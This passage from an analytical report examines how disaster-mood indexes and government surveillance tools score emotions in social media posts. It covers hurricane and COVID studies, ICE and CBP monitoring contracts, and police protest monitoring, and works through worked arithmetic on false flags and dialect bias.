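According to its website, the Hedonometer takes in about 200 million English words a day from a random tenth of all tweets. Its creators accept that counting words works badly on small collections of text but argue that it works well at this scale. A large sample cancels random mistakes, but not a mistake that recurs whenever people discuss a certain topic. After a storm, for example, "food" raises the score even when people are writing that they have none. The day of Osama bin Laden's death scored very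 low because the tweets were full of words about a hated man and a violent death, although many people expected it to look like a celebration. The creators recommend checking which words moved the score. They present the Hedonometer as a research instrument and don't report that any agency acted on it.

### Comparing a region with its own past

Without a baseline, an analyst can blame a disaster for a pattern that was already there. *Spatio-Temporal Distribution of Negative Emotions in New York City* maps about a million tweets from before, during and after Superstorm Sandy in 2012. Rates of negative emotion clustered most clearly on Staten Island, but the clustering had begun before the storm.

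Bathina, ten Thij and Bollen (2022), in *Quantifying societal emotional resilience to natural disasters from geo-located social media content*, used a moving baseline for four hurricanes (Harvey, Irma, Florence and Dorian). They drew a box around each affected region and took the English tweets inside it from a 10% sample of Twitter. They scored each tweet with VADER, the word list mentioned earlier, which also has rules for negation and capital letters. They compared each day's average score with the average for the same weekday in the previous four weeks. They estimated the uncertainty of both averages from 10,000 random resamples and counted a drop only if the two 95% ranges didn't overlap.

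Sentiment fell significantly wherever a hurricane made landfall, and returned to normal within one or two weeks. Hurricane Dorian never hit Alabama, although President Trump had said it would, and it only skimmed Florida. Sentiment in both states barely changed. The Alabama result rests on just 2,760 tweets, but the Florida sample was more than twice as large as the one from the Carolinas, where Dorian made landfall and sentiment clearly fell. The method therefore seems to detect the effect of a storm's arrival, not just talk about storms.

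Bathina and colleagues suggest that the quick recovery shows emotional resilience, but they also cite research in which people took 16 months to recover mentally from a disaster. A regional average can return to normal because most people have gone back to posting about everyday topics, while a flooded minority is still living in shelters. Part of the initial drop may also come from people repeating official alerts rather than from a change in mood, since "warning" became the most distinctive emotional word in tweets during Florence. The researchers analysed the tweets afterwards, so no agency could use the results during the storms.

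### Alerts during COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) built a system for live use called EARS (Early AI-Supported Response with Social Listening). McGowan (2022), in *World Health Organization's Early AI-supported Response with Social Listening Platform*, defines social listening broadly, to include detecting topics and opinions as well as emotions. EARS sorts posts about COVID-19 into 41 topics, such as immunity, pandemic fatigue and civil unrest, and identifies posts that contain questions, but it doesn't score emotions.

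White, Gombert and colleagues (2023), in *Using Machine Learning Technology (Early Artificial Intelligence–Supported Response With Social Listening Platform)*, describe a pilot in 30 countries and nine languages, which collected 215 million posts between December 2020 and February 2022. Each week, the system compared the number of posts on a topic with the average for the previous four weeks:

change = (this week's posts − four-week average) / four-week average

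A rise of 15% or more triggered an alert. An agency could apply the same rule to the share of posts that a model labels as frightened.

The 15% threshold, which the WHO team based on its analysts' experience, produces a great many alerts. In the United Kingdom, where the researchers counted alerts for men's and women's posts separately, the average topic triggered about 27 over the whole period. Across 41 topics, that comes to well over a dozen a week for one country. A fixed percentage also works badly for small topics. A topic that normally gets 20 posts a week will reach 23 or more by chance in over a quarter of weeks, while one that normally gets 2,000 will almost never reach 2,300 by chance.

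The sorting also performed worse in Spanish than in English, with F1 scores of 0.53 and 0.74, and left about two-thirds of the collected posts without a topic.

White and colleagues say that EARS drew analysts' attention to concerns about vaccine side effects, questions about the cause of the virus and worries about restrictions on movement. They don't name a message or policy that changed as a result, so it isn't clear how much difference the system made. Its focus on questions is probably more useful to a health department than an emotion score would be. If many people suddenly ask whether a vaccine is safe in pregnancy, officials know what to explain, but they can't tell from a rise in fear alone what caused it.

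### Why agencies want these systems

Surveys are slow when agencies most need them, because interviewers can't easily reach people while a hurricane is making landfall. *Space-Time Dependence of Emotions on Twitter after a Natural Disaster* adds that researchers usually start surveys after a disaster, when people may misremember how they felt. People write social media posts during the disaster, without a researcher prompting them.

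Scoring the posts is also cheap. At about $20 per million posts, the price given earlier, an agency could now score everything EARS collected in its pilot for about $4,300, though it would also have to pay for the posts.

Tweets could also show public mood in more local detail than surveys. The polling company YouGov asks about 2,000 people in the United Kingdom about their mood each week, which is enough for a national trend but averages only three people per parliamentary constituency. Garcia, Pellert and colleagues (2021), in *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large*, analysed 1.5 billion British tweets from two years, or about 2 million a day. If 1% to 2% of them had coordinates, each constituency would average 30 to 65 tweets a day, although one person can write several of them.

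### What a baseline cancels

Rearranging the earlier formula for correcting a model's counts shows what the model will report when *p* is the true share of angry posts:

observed share = true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

As an illustration, suppose two districts differ only in dialect, 20% of posts in each are angry, and a model finds 80% of those angry posts. With the false positive rates that Dorn and colleagues measured for SpanEmo, 25% on General American English and 60% on African American English, the model would label 36% of posts as angry in the General American English district and 64% in the African American English district.

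Comparing each district with its own past removes this 28-point gap, because the same error was there before the crisis. If anger stays the same, neither district's line moves. But suppose that anger doubles in both districts, from 20% to 40%:

| False positive rate | Observed anger before | Observed anger after | Increase in points | Increase relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36% | 47% | 11 | 31% |
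| 60% | 64% | 68% | 4 | 6% |

The observed change is the real change multiplied by the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. That difference is 0.55 in the first district and 0.20 in the second. If the agency set its alert at 15% above the baseline, it would detect the change in the first district and miss the one in the second. The bias that makes speakers of African American English look angry on an ordinary day can therefore hide a real change in their mood during a crisis.

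A baseline also fails if the mix of writers changes. Suppose that 30% of a district's posts are in African American English before a storm and 50% afterwards, because many other residents have left. Even if true anger stays at 20%, observed anger rises from 44% to 50%. This false rise is larger than the rise that a real doubling of anger produced in the second district.

### Tests against surveys

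The survey evidence broadly fits this arithmetic. Indexes have tracked one population over time fairly well, but some have been very poor at comparing places.

Garcia and colleagues compared their British tweets with YouGov's weekly survey from 2019 to 2021. They used a word list and a trained model. They registered their predictions for the last part of that period in advance, which made it harder to pick whichever method gave the best results afterwards.

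| Survey answer | Method | Correlation, first period | Correlation, prediction period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | Word list | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Sad | Trained model | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared | Word list | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Scared | Trained model | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Happy | Word list | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Happy | Trained model | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Most of these results are respectable. The researchers compared them with parallel weekly polls before the 2020 US election, which correlated with each other at 0.66 for support for Joe Biden and 0.53 for Donald Trump. The results for fear, which a health agency would particularly want to follow, held up much worse than those for sadness. The first period included a huge spike in anxiety when the pandemic began, which was probably easier to detect than the smaller changes that came later.

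It is surprising that the method works, since Twitter users are not typical of the population. Garcia and colleagues suggest that it works because users also report the feelings of people around them. Tweets with sad words were 75% more likely than others to refer to a third person. If this explanation is right, the index may represent people who never post, but calling it a measure of how the writers feel would then be less accurate.

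Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022), in *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, found even closer agreement in Austria. For 20 days in November 2020, readers of the newspaper *Der Standard* reported their mood on its website, 268,128 times in all. The daily share of good moods correlated at 0.93 with the sentiment of posts in the paper's own forum. The correlation with Austrian tweets was 0.63, and rose to 0.90 when the researchers allowed for a one-day delay, an adjustment they made after seeing the data. The test was short, and the forum result covers readers of a single newspaper. The negative word list had a correlation of only 0.03 on the forum, and the researchers suspect that Austrians complain in dialect words that the list doesn't contain.

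Comparisons between places look much less reliable. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion tweets with 1.73 million responses to a Gallup survey across 1,208 US counties. The Hedonometer's word list tended to give higher scores to counties where people were less satisfied with their lives (a correlation of −0.27). According to the Hedonometer website, however, its measure agrees very well with traditional surveys.

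A few very common words caused much of the problem. People used "lol", "love" and "good" more in counties with lower incomes and lower wellbeing, and misleading positive words like these were especially common in the South. Removing 15 words from the list raised its correlation with survey happiness from −0.07 to 0.16. Models trained on labelled text did better. A model trained directly on the survey results did best, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.64, but it can't be built without survey data. None of the methods predicted worry well.

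Even a high correlation doesn't show that an index has the right level, because an index that is always 30 points too high still correlates perfectly with the truth. None of these tests covers one town in one week, which is the scale a relief agency would want.

Ma and colleagues' results show how much such local estimates can vary between models. They scored towns from −1 (all emotional posts negative) to 1 (all positive). For Pasadena, near the Eaton fire, a language model produced −0.61 and a text-only encoder −0.47. A third model, which also used data on people's movements and training examples from similar cities, produced +0.25. The third model had the best overall F1 score in California (0.59), but the language model was better at recognising negative posts (0.54 against 0.44). These scores therefore don't establish whether Pasadena's posts were mostly negative or mostly positive,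 and an official who saw only one of the maps wouldn't know that the result was in doubt.

### People who don't appear on the map

Some places have hardly any posts to score. In Ma and colleagues' original sample, several Californian communities outside the big cities had no negative posts. Riverside's figures, 25% positive and 41.67% negative, would match 3 and 5 posts out of 12. The researchers supplemented small samples with posts from similar cities, which raised Merced's positive share from 0% to 34%. The added posts may help train a model, but they come from people who live elsewhere.

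A disaster can also stop the people it hits hardest from posting. *Local information sources received the most attention from Puerto Ricans* set out to study how Puerto Ricans communicated after Hurricane Maria in 2017, but most of them had no phone reception for most of the period. Suppose half of a town loses power, and 60% of people in that half are frightened, compared with 20% in the other half. The true figure for the town is 40%. If only one person in five in the half without power can still post, an index based on the posts will show 27%. When the power comes back, the index will rise to 40% even if nobody has become more frightened, and officials may think the situation is getting worse.

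Studies of who posts during disasters point in different directions:

- **Damage.** In research on Hurricane Sandy that Bathina and colleagues cite, storm-related tweets increased in mildly damaged places and decreased in the worst-hit ones. Other work on Sandy, summarised in *Examining hurricane–related social media topics longitudinally and at scale*, found more activity near the storm's centre and the coast, where damage was greater. After Japan's 2011 disaster, the worst-hit district had the most tweets per head about the Fukushima nuclear accident, according to *Analysis of the Regionality of the Number of Tweets*. It had about 96 per 100,000 people, against 8 in areas outside the disaster zone.
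- **Income and age.** During Sandy, younger, male and better-educated populations tweeted more. Activity rose with income and then fell again among the very wealthy. Socially vulnerable communities were underrepresented even before the storm arrived. *Examining Data Imbalance in Crowdsourced Reports for Improving Flash Flood Situational Awareness* (2022) describes research on Sandy in which a community's socioeconomic profile predicted its disaster tweets better than its population or the damage it suffered.
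- **Race.** Ma and colleagues cite a study in which White users were overrepresented in disaster discussions on Twitter, and Black and Hispanic people underrepresented. Yet in Jaidka and colleagues' general sample, Black and Hispanic users made up a larger share than in the US population, according to estimates based on their language.

The findings on race are compatible if many people use the platform without joining the conversations that researchers collect. Ma and colleagues, for example, searched for terms such as "wildfire" and "California fire", which most posts in Spanish would not contain.

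The type of post also matters. During Hurricane Harvey, communities with better social and geographical conditions sent more disaster-related tweets, according to a study that Bathina and colleagues cite. But *Social Media for Emergency Rescue* (2021) examines 3,062 tweets from the same storm that appeared to ask for rescue, and most came from low-lying areas with heavier rainfall and more socially vulnerable residents. An agency that counted all tweets might have sent help to the wrong places. Looking for direct requests would have worked better and did not require emotion scores, though many of the requests lacked a location or other details that rescuers needed.

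An unrepresentative sample doesn't always distort the results. Jaidka and colleagues reweighted their tweets and the survey to match each county's age, gender, income and education, and the correlations changed by less than 0.10. Garcia and colleagues also got similar results whether or not they corrected for the surplus of men on Twitter. But both teams had enormous samples. Reweighting gives more influence to the few members of a group who do post, so it can't recover the views of people who can't post because they have no electricity.

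Being absent from social media may have lasting consequences. A year after Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines in 2013, the researcher Mirca Madianou found many low-income participants still in temporary housing, while middle-class social media users had recovered well. *Examining Data Imbalance* cites this as evidence that being heard online helped people recover. The middle-class users' money surely helped too, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

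Kate Crawford and Megan Finn argue more broadly in *The Limits of Crisis Data* (2015) that studies based on social media tend to treat a disaster as a brief event that starts and ends with a burst of posts, leaving out the inequality that preceded it and the long recovery afterwards. The one-to-two-week recovery in the hurricane study is open to this objection. They also warn that people in danger reveal things they would normally keep private, and have little control over what others do with the information. This problem is difficult to resolve because the information can also be useful. The Harvey study collected addresses where people had needed help, which could guide future evacuations, but those people had published their addresses to be rescued.

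### Losing access to the posts

Many of these projects depended on Twitter, which supplied 93% of the posts in the EARS pilot and all of those in the British and hurricane studies. In February 2023, the company was ending free access to the software interface that researchers used to collect tweets (Allem, 2023). The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* reported that the cutoff also caused problems for emergency responders and public transport agencies. The Hedonometer's live updates ended the same year, according to the trade site Everything PR News.

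Monitoring has continued through commercial services such as Brandwatch, which Ma and colleagues used to obtain posts about the 2025 fires. Agencies with enough money can use these services too, but a university team that wants to check an agency's map may now have to buy the data first.

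## How border and immigration agencies score posts and people

Border and immigration agencies usually need to know who wrote a post, because they make decisions about individuals, such as whether to question a traveller, refuse a visa or investigate someone who has threatened an officer. The best-documented examples come from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), since journalists and civil liberties groups have obtained many of its records. Two of its agencies have bought tools that analyse posts: Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which checks people and goods crossing the border, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country.

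A contract shows that an agency paid for a product, a brochure shows only what the vendor claims, and a tender shows only what the agency wanted. Public records seldom show what officials did with the scores.

### Charting one person's emotions

CBP has bought software from Fivecast, which sells a monitoring tool called ONYX. Fivecast's product overview, described in 404 Media's *The A.I. Surveillance Tool DHS Uses to Detect ‘Sentiment and Emotion’*, explains how a user can build a profile of someone by starting with a phrase. Its example is the Boogaloo movement, a far-right paramilitary group in the United States. The user types a phrase such as "civil war 2", selects one of the accounts that ONYX finds, and collects everything available from that account on the platform. ONYX then maps the person's connections. Fivecast also advertises detection of "risk terms and phrases" in several languages.

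The overview includes charts that track the six emotions on Ekman's list over time: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. One chart shows peaks in a single target's anger and disgust in early 2020.

A chart like this uses far fewer posts than a map of a city. If someone posts five times a day, one joke misread as anger raises that day's share of angry posts by 20 percentage points. Comparing a person's scores with their own past scores cancels out a constant error, as it does for a district, but a peak may only reflect a change of subject. Someone who starts posting about a violent film or a relative's illness will use darker words for a while.

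CBP spent nearly $350,000 on Fivecast software in 2019, more than $650,000 in 2020, about $1.2 million in 2021 and almost $1.17 million in 2022, a total of roughly $3.4 million. Internal CBP documents link the purchases to several offices, including the Counter Network Division, which Yahoo News reported in 2021 had gathered information on journalists. A supervisor there had told investigators that "there is no guidelines, we are the ones making the guidelines". CBP told 404 Media that it uses technology to analyse public information about travellers who it believes may threaten public safety, national security or lawful trade and travel.

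These records show that CBP bought Fivecast's software and which offices wanted it, but not whether officers looked at the emotion charts or whether a peak in anger ever led to someone being stopped. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) accused CBP of relying on "junk science". That criticism is too sweeping for emotion scoring in general, but fairer for a chart of one person's emotions, since models so often misclassify individual writers' emotions.

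### Searching for "derogatory" posts

ICE used an earlier tool, Giant Oak Search Technology (GOST), to look for posts that were "derogatory" to the United States. The ACLU obtained records about the tool through a lawsuit, and 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Database for Finding 'Derogatory' Online Speech* describes them. An analyst entered a name, address, email address or country of citizenship, and GOST returned a ranking from 0 to 100. The analyst could then open a person's entry to view images and "potentially derogatory" posts, and mark items with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

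The ranking estimated relevance to the analyst's task, not emotion. "Derogatory" is closer to a judgement of the writer's stance. A joke about the president, a complaint about a visa officer and praise for a terrorist group could all count as derogatory, although only the last suggests any danger.

In 2016, ICE's investigative arm, Homeland Security Investigations, piloted the tool on people who might overstay their visas, starting with applicants at particular visa offices in "countries of concern". ICE planned to follow their posts from the application to the end of their stay. An ICE unit was also working with Giant Oak to improve how the software filtered Arabic names. Julie Mao of Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, said the records raised concerns about discriminatory targeting of Arab communities. The work could equally have reduced mistaken matches, which are common when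 one Arabic name is spelled several ways in Latin letters. But a programme that selects people by country will expose some language communities to its errors far more than others.

ICE paid Giant Oak more than $10 million from 2017 onwards. Procurement records show a contract between the company and DHS ending in August 2022, but The Intercept still listed Giant Oak among ICE's suppliers in February 2025. It is unclear whether ICE uses Giant Oak's tool today.

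### Newer tools: Tangles and Zignal

ICE bought two products, Webloc and Tangles, from Penlink in September 2025 for $2 million, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026). Webloc shows which phones were in a given place at a given time and where else they have been. Tangles analyses social media and can rate the sentiment of a target's post, try to identify faces in an image and put an account on a watch list. How often ICE uses the sentiment ratings is not on record.

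In the same month, a five-year, $5.7 million contract for licences to Zignal Labs, another monitoring platform, became public. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) reports that ICE bought the licences through a reseller, Carahsoft. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *United States* (2025) carries a report that Zignal processes more than 8 billion posts a day in over 100 languages. That figure doesn't measure accuracy in any of those languages, and the reported price and capacity don't show that ICE uses Zignal to score emotions.

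In October 2025, ICE also asked companies about supplying analysts for its Targeting Operations Division, which locates people for deportation. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations* (2025) quotes the aim of obtaining "real-time and mission critical person-specific information", such as addresses, vehicles and associates, partly from social media. This was a request for information, not a contract. Emotion scores are of little use to analysts trying to locate people.

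### How ICE came to count negative posts

Sentiment ratings are most prominent in an ICE programme to protect its own staff. In March 2020, ICE hired Barbaricum, a Washington defence and intelligence contractor, to monitor threats. HigherGov's *Definitive Contract 70CMSW20C00000001*, a record compiled from federal data, lists the contract's original maximum as $5,466,684, which ICE later raised to $6,028,416. Between 2020 and 2023, Barbaricum billed for the equivalent of only about two to four full-time workers a year.

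ICE then began looking for a successor, and the public learned of the sentiment ratings from The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You’re Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025), published that February. The new request was nearly identical to the one from 2020, so ICE had probably wanted such ratings for years. The new request still listed Vine and StumbleUpon, which closed in 2017 and 2018, among the sites to monitor.

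In the request, ICE asked the contractor to measure general hostility as well as threats. The contractor was to rate social media sentiment as positive, neutral or negative by time of day, week and month. Its daily reports, required even when there was nothing to report, were to include the "total number of negative references to ICE found in social media". ICE wanted separate totals for threats against its leaders, employees and facilities, so its own categories distinguish criticism from threats.

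The same contractor was to build files on people. When it identified a threat, it had 24 hours to send ICE an ad hoc report of whatever it found in public records, including the person's legal name, date of birth, Social Security number, addresses, employer, vehicle registration and criminal history. If it could not fully identify the person, ICE would accept a photograph, a possible school or possible relatives. ICE also asked for psychological profiles, facial recognition and the content of deleted messages.

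The rules for deciding who counted as a threat were loose. ICE told contractors to look for signs such as posts showing weapons, but also for "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies". It asked them to identify anyone whose language might lead to violence once it had "reached a level of concern", which ICE did not define in its list of tasks. ICE also wanted to know which websites someone had visited before making a threat, but contractors could not enter restricted sites or contact the people they were watching, and it is hard to see how they could learn this from public posts.

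A basic sentiment model would also miscount negative references to ICE, because a post's tone often differs from the writer's attitude towards the agency. "Thank God ICE didn't come to our street today" sounds positive, although the writer fears ICE. A supporter could write "Disgusting criminals, glad ICE got them", which is full of negative words. To count criticism of ICE, the contractor would need a model that rates attitudes towards ICE specifically and has been tested on posts like these.

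### From the public mood to a user's emotions

ICE revised its requirements in a work statement marked as final edits on 28 May 2025. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports that the statement covered Facebook, X, Instagram, Flickr, Snapchat, Bluesky, LinkedIn, Reddit and Pinterest. The contractor was to monitor "all social media activities" there in real time, rate posts about ICE and flag negative references in daily summaries. It was also to track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months. Hopkins (2026), in *WARNING*, a newsletter strongly opposed to the programme, describes this clause similarly.

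With that clause, ICE asked for something much like the ONYX chart. The February request had asked for sentiment over a period, but not for a single user. Charting one user's emotions encourages officials to treat a rise in anger as a warning, although many people become angrier during an immigration crackdown without becoming dangerous.

In a notice on 4 June, ICE asked small businesses whether they could do the job described in an attached work statement. They had a week to reply in no more than five pages, according to SAM Daily's *Threat_Mitigation_and_Monitoring* (2025).

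In August 2025, ICE approved a privacy impact assessment, the document in which a US agency explains how a system will handle personal information. The assessment put the monitoring under Homeland Security Investigations and the Office of Professional Responsibility, which normally investigates misconduct by ICE's own employees. According to YAC News, ICE said in the assessment that it would not directly notify people whose posts it captured. People could avoid collection only by not posting or by restricting who could see their posts.

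On 22 September, two days after Barbaricum's contract was due to end, ICE gave the work to Amivero, a small company in Virginia that had competed against 15 others. The order allows up to $8,186,089 over three years, or about $2.7 million a year, roughly two and a half times what the Barbaricum contract allowed. Federal data list an average of 15 full-time staff. ICE has so far committed $3.4 million.

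The order confirms that ICE bought a monitoring service, but it doesn't show whether Amivero scores users' emotions, which software it uses or how often that software is wrong.

According to Raw Story's *ICE builds round-the-clock hunt to unmask online accounts saying 'naughty' things* (2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation in August 2026 described a round-the-clock search of Facebook, Instagram and X, in which private contractors flag posts they consider a threat to ICE's agents or mission. YAC News, citing the same investigation, says the Office of Professional Responsibility's contractors write daily reports and compile dossiers on the people they flag. The dossiers list many of the details that ICE had specified in its request, including workplace and Social Security number.

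On 1 December 2026, the Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, published the investigation that drew wide attention to the May work statement and the privacy assessment. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) recounts one of its cases, that of the New York content creator Paigelynn Gonyea. At a polling site in June 2026, two ICE agents gave Gonyea a written warning about a post that named the agent who had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. DHS later alleged that Gonyea had published the agent's home address, which Gonyea denies. Maxwell's account does not connect the visit to a sentiment score, and a contractor could have found the post by searching for the agent's name. The case therefore shows that a post can lead to a visit, but not that emotion scoring plays a part.

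### The department's reply

DHS says its officers face coordinated campaigns of violence. In its request, ICE had cited threats that began online and led to physical attacks on its buildings and employees' homes. Any employer facing such attacks would have good reason to look for threats. DHS has also called the allegation that it tries to "squash" free speech "categorically FALSE", and said it subpoenaed users' identities as part of investigations into threats and the publication of officers' personal details.

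After the investigation appeared in December, DHS denied carrying out mass surveillance and said it respects civil liberties when it uses technology against crime. The privacy assessment offers some support for this. According to YAC News, ICE stated in the assessment that every tool the two offices use runs searches built on "threat-based keywords".

If every search starts from words associated with threats, the method is hard to reconcile with the work statement, because most criticism of ICE contains no such words and a contractor couldn't count all negative references to the agency. Either the count covers only a small part of the criticism, or the "threat-based" keywords include terms as broad as the agency's name. ICE could show which is true by publishing its list of keywords, or at least their categories.

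There is less public evidence on human review. 404 Media cites the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma's account of PATRIOT, a separate system that checks visa applicants against government databases and returns a red or green light. A Homeland Security Investigations officer always reviews the result, and a consular officer makes the final decision. In the protection programme, contractors write the reports, so people presumably read the flagged posts, but this doesn't show that anyone is required to check a sentiment rating before it enters a file.

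Critics dispute how many of the targets are dangerous. Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer who has represented people investigated over their posts, said the cases she had seen involved rude remarks and "nothing that comes close to true threats". Regan would see more of the cases where the threat claim is weak, since people with a strong defence have more reason to contact a civil liberties lawyer. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said ICE appears to be using threats as an excuse to pursue people who say things it doesn't like (comment reproduced on EPIC's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’*).

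DHS supports its case with percentages, including an 8,000% increase in death threats since Donald Trump returned to office. That could mean a rise from 1 threat to 81, or from 100 to 8,100. The department did not provide the annual count when reporters asked. Brewminate's *ICE Is Monitoring and Tracking Dissenters on Social Media* criticises a press release for backing the figure with only four examples. One was an unclear Spanish-language TikTok video that could conceivably be read as a death threat. The missing count would help outsiders judge the monitoring, because the number of false alarms for each real threat depends on how common threats are.

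### How many flags would be false

Suppose a contractor scans one million posts, and 100 of them contain real threats. Its model detects 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts. These numbers are invented because DHS's real figures are not public.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other posts | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

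Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or about 1 in 112. A false positive rate of 1% is also low for an emotion model. GPT-4o mini wrongly detected anger in 12% of the Los Angeles tweets that expressed none. At that error rate, a contractor that treated anger as a warning sign would flag about 120,000 harmless posts in every million.

A keyword search would help by raising the share of threats among the posts that reach the model. It might keep 20,000 of the million posts, including 80 of the 100 threats. With the same detection rate and a false positive rate of 1%, the model would flag 72 threats and about 200 harmless posts, so more than a quarter of its flags would be correct. But the false positive rate would probably rise, because posts that contain "kill" or "shoot" are the hardest to classify. People also write that their feet are killing them or that they are shooting a video.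 If the rate rose to 10%, the model would flag nearly 2,000 harmless posts, and only about 1 flag in 29 would be correct. The search would also miss 20 threats whose writers avoided the keywords.

Human reviewers can remove many of the remaining errors if they have time. At five minutes each, checking all 10,089 flags in the first example would take about 840 hours, or a week and a half for 15 people working on nothing else. Barbaricum billed for only 3,942 hours in all of 2023. If the reviewers kept every real threat and cleared 95% of the false flags, about 500 harmless posts would remain alongside 90 threats, so roughly five out of six remaining posts would be harmless.

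### Who would get the false flags

If the model handled some dialects worse than others, the false flags could disproportionately affect people who speak those dialects. SpanEmo and roberta-go-emotions both wrongly detected anger 2.3 times as often in tweets dense with African American English as in other tweets. Nobody has shown that this ratio applies to threat detection or to any tool that DHS uses, but it gives an idea of how large the effect could be.

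If a group writes a share *g* of the harmless posts and its false positive rate is *k* times everyone else's, its share of the false flags is:

share = gk / (gk + 1 − g)

For a group that writes 15% of the posts, with a ratio of 2.3, the result is 0.345 / (0.345 + 0.85), or about 29%. Keeping the overall false positive rate at 1%, the million posts would divide roughly like this:

| Writers | Posts | False positive rate | False flags |
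|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 150,000 | 1.9% | 2,900 |
| Everyone else | 850,000 | 0.8% | 7,100 |

If both sets of writers made threats at the same rate, the model would produce about 210 false flags for every real threat it found in the group, and about 90 for every one among everyone else. A better model would not necessarily change the group's share of false flags. Cutting every error rate by a factor of ten would leave about 1,000 false flags in total, but 29% of them would still fall on the group. With GPT-4o mini's ratio of 2.8, the share would be 33%.

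Reviewers could widen the gap if they are less familiar with how the group's members joke and swear. Suppose they wrongly keep 10% of the false flags on the group but only 5% of those on other writers. The group would then account for about 45% of the harmless posts that stay in the files. The Los Angeles study gives some reason for concern, since profanity influenced annotators who didn't speak the dialect more than those who did.

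Following users over time increases their risk of being falsely flagged, because each new post is another chance of an error. At the rates in the table, someone outside the group who writes 50 harmless posts has about a 34% chance of at least one false flag, compared with about 62% for someone in the group. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice, errors would probably cluster, so a person who habitually uses a word the model misclassifies would be flagged repeatedly, and an official might mistake this for a pattern of hostility.

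It is unclear whether any border or immigration agency has published its error rates by dialect or language. ICE did not include them among the tasks and reports it requested, and 404 Media reported none in its accounts of ONYX and Giant Oak. ICE also set no accuracy target for the positive, neutral and negative ratings. It left quality control to a plan that the contractor would write within 15 working days of winning the contract. For threats in a foreign language, ICE asked for the original text and an English translation, but the translation may hide the tone an officer needs to judge.

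## Watching protest and public anger

Police forces often begin by monitoring a protest, a topic or a place rather than a person. An analyst collects posts that mention a march, or that come from the streets around it, and looks for a surge in posts or a more hostile tone. If the change looks like a warning sign, the analyst reads the posts behind it and picks accounts to examine more closely. The monitoring then shifts from the crowd to individuals, which is where border and immigration agencies usually start.

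Emotion software could help detect a change in a crowd's mood and pick out accounts. In the best-documented American cases, however, the software matched words and places, and a person judged how hostile the posts were.

### Geofeedia and Black Lives Matter

Geofeedia let police draw a boundary on a map and read public posts from inside it, or receive alerts about chosen words. The company said it had 500 law enforcement and public safety clients. In *Facebook, Instagram, and Twitter Provided Data Access for a Surveillance Product*, Cagle (2016) published emails in which Geofeedia staff promoted the tool for monitoring protests. The Washington Times (2016) reported that during the 2015 riots in Baltimore, a Geofeedia employee volunteered to draw the boundaries and set up alerts for the county police.

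Geofeedia also offered features closer to emotion detection. The emails that Cagle lists include one about "sentiment" analytics and another about alerts triggered by emoji. They do not show whether any police force used these features.

Boston's records give the most detail about actual use. Eledroos and Crockford (2018) examined about 1,900 alerts sent to the city's police, all based on keywords rather than emotion scores. During a trial in November 2014, the police tracked "protest", "Ferguson" and #blacklivesmatter. Their searches picked up a Facebook post by Tito Jackson, a city councillor, about poverty, health care and police brutality. In March 2016, an analyst used the monitoring tool to review posts by school students who had walked out over budget cuts.

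About 67% of the alerts were in a category the police called "Islamic Extremist Terminology". It included "ISIS" but also ordinary words such as "ummah" (Arabic for "community"), which flagged an invitation to a charity walk. The police used samples from Geofeedia to help choose their terms.

Eledroos and Crockford, who wrote for the civil liberties group that obtained the records, found no post that linked anyone to terrorism or violence. If they read the posts correctly, real threats were probably rarer than 3 in 1,900, or about 1 in 630, because a higher rate would almost certainly have produced at least one such post. The records don't show what analysts did with the alerts, so an unrecorded benefit remains possible.

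### A hashtag search in Oregon

In September 2015, an agent at the Oregon Department of Justice tried out Digital Stakeout, a tool that searches for keywords within a chosen area. The agent combined #blacklivesmatter with a hashtag that cursed the police and limited the search to Salem, the state capital. According to *Investigation Report* (Walker, 2016), the results included tweets by Erious Johnson, the department's director of civil rights.

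One tweet showed a silhouetted figure in crosshairs with the caption "consider yourselves warned". The agent took the figure for a police officer and wrote a report on possible threats. The image was the logo of the rap group Public Enemy, and its creator has said the figure represents the Black man in America as a target. None of the tweets attached to the report contained the hashtag that cursed the police.

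Wilson (2015) reported in *Oregon Orders A Stop To Surveillance Of Black Lives Matter Supporters* that the attorney general, Ellen Rosenblum, said the search was for threats or anti-police sentiment. Digital Stakeout didn't score emotions, so the agent had to judge the feeling by eye. Walker found that the lack of anyone with a different point of view contributed to the mistake. A senior lawyer recognised the logo as soon as he read a detailed description of it, but by then the report was already on its way to Rosenblum.

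The agent argued that other agencies had linked the hashtag to riots and threats, and Walker did find memos from two other states about such threats. That might justify looking for people who were making threats, but not treating everyone who used the hashtag as a suspect. The mistake also resembles those that Dorn and colleagues found among annotators who didn't speak African American English, because in both cases an outsider mistook a familiar cultural form for hostility.

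### The Postal Service's covert programme

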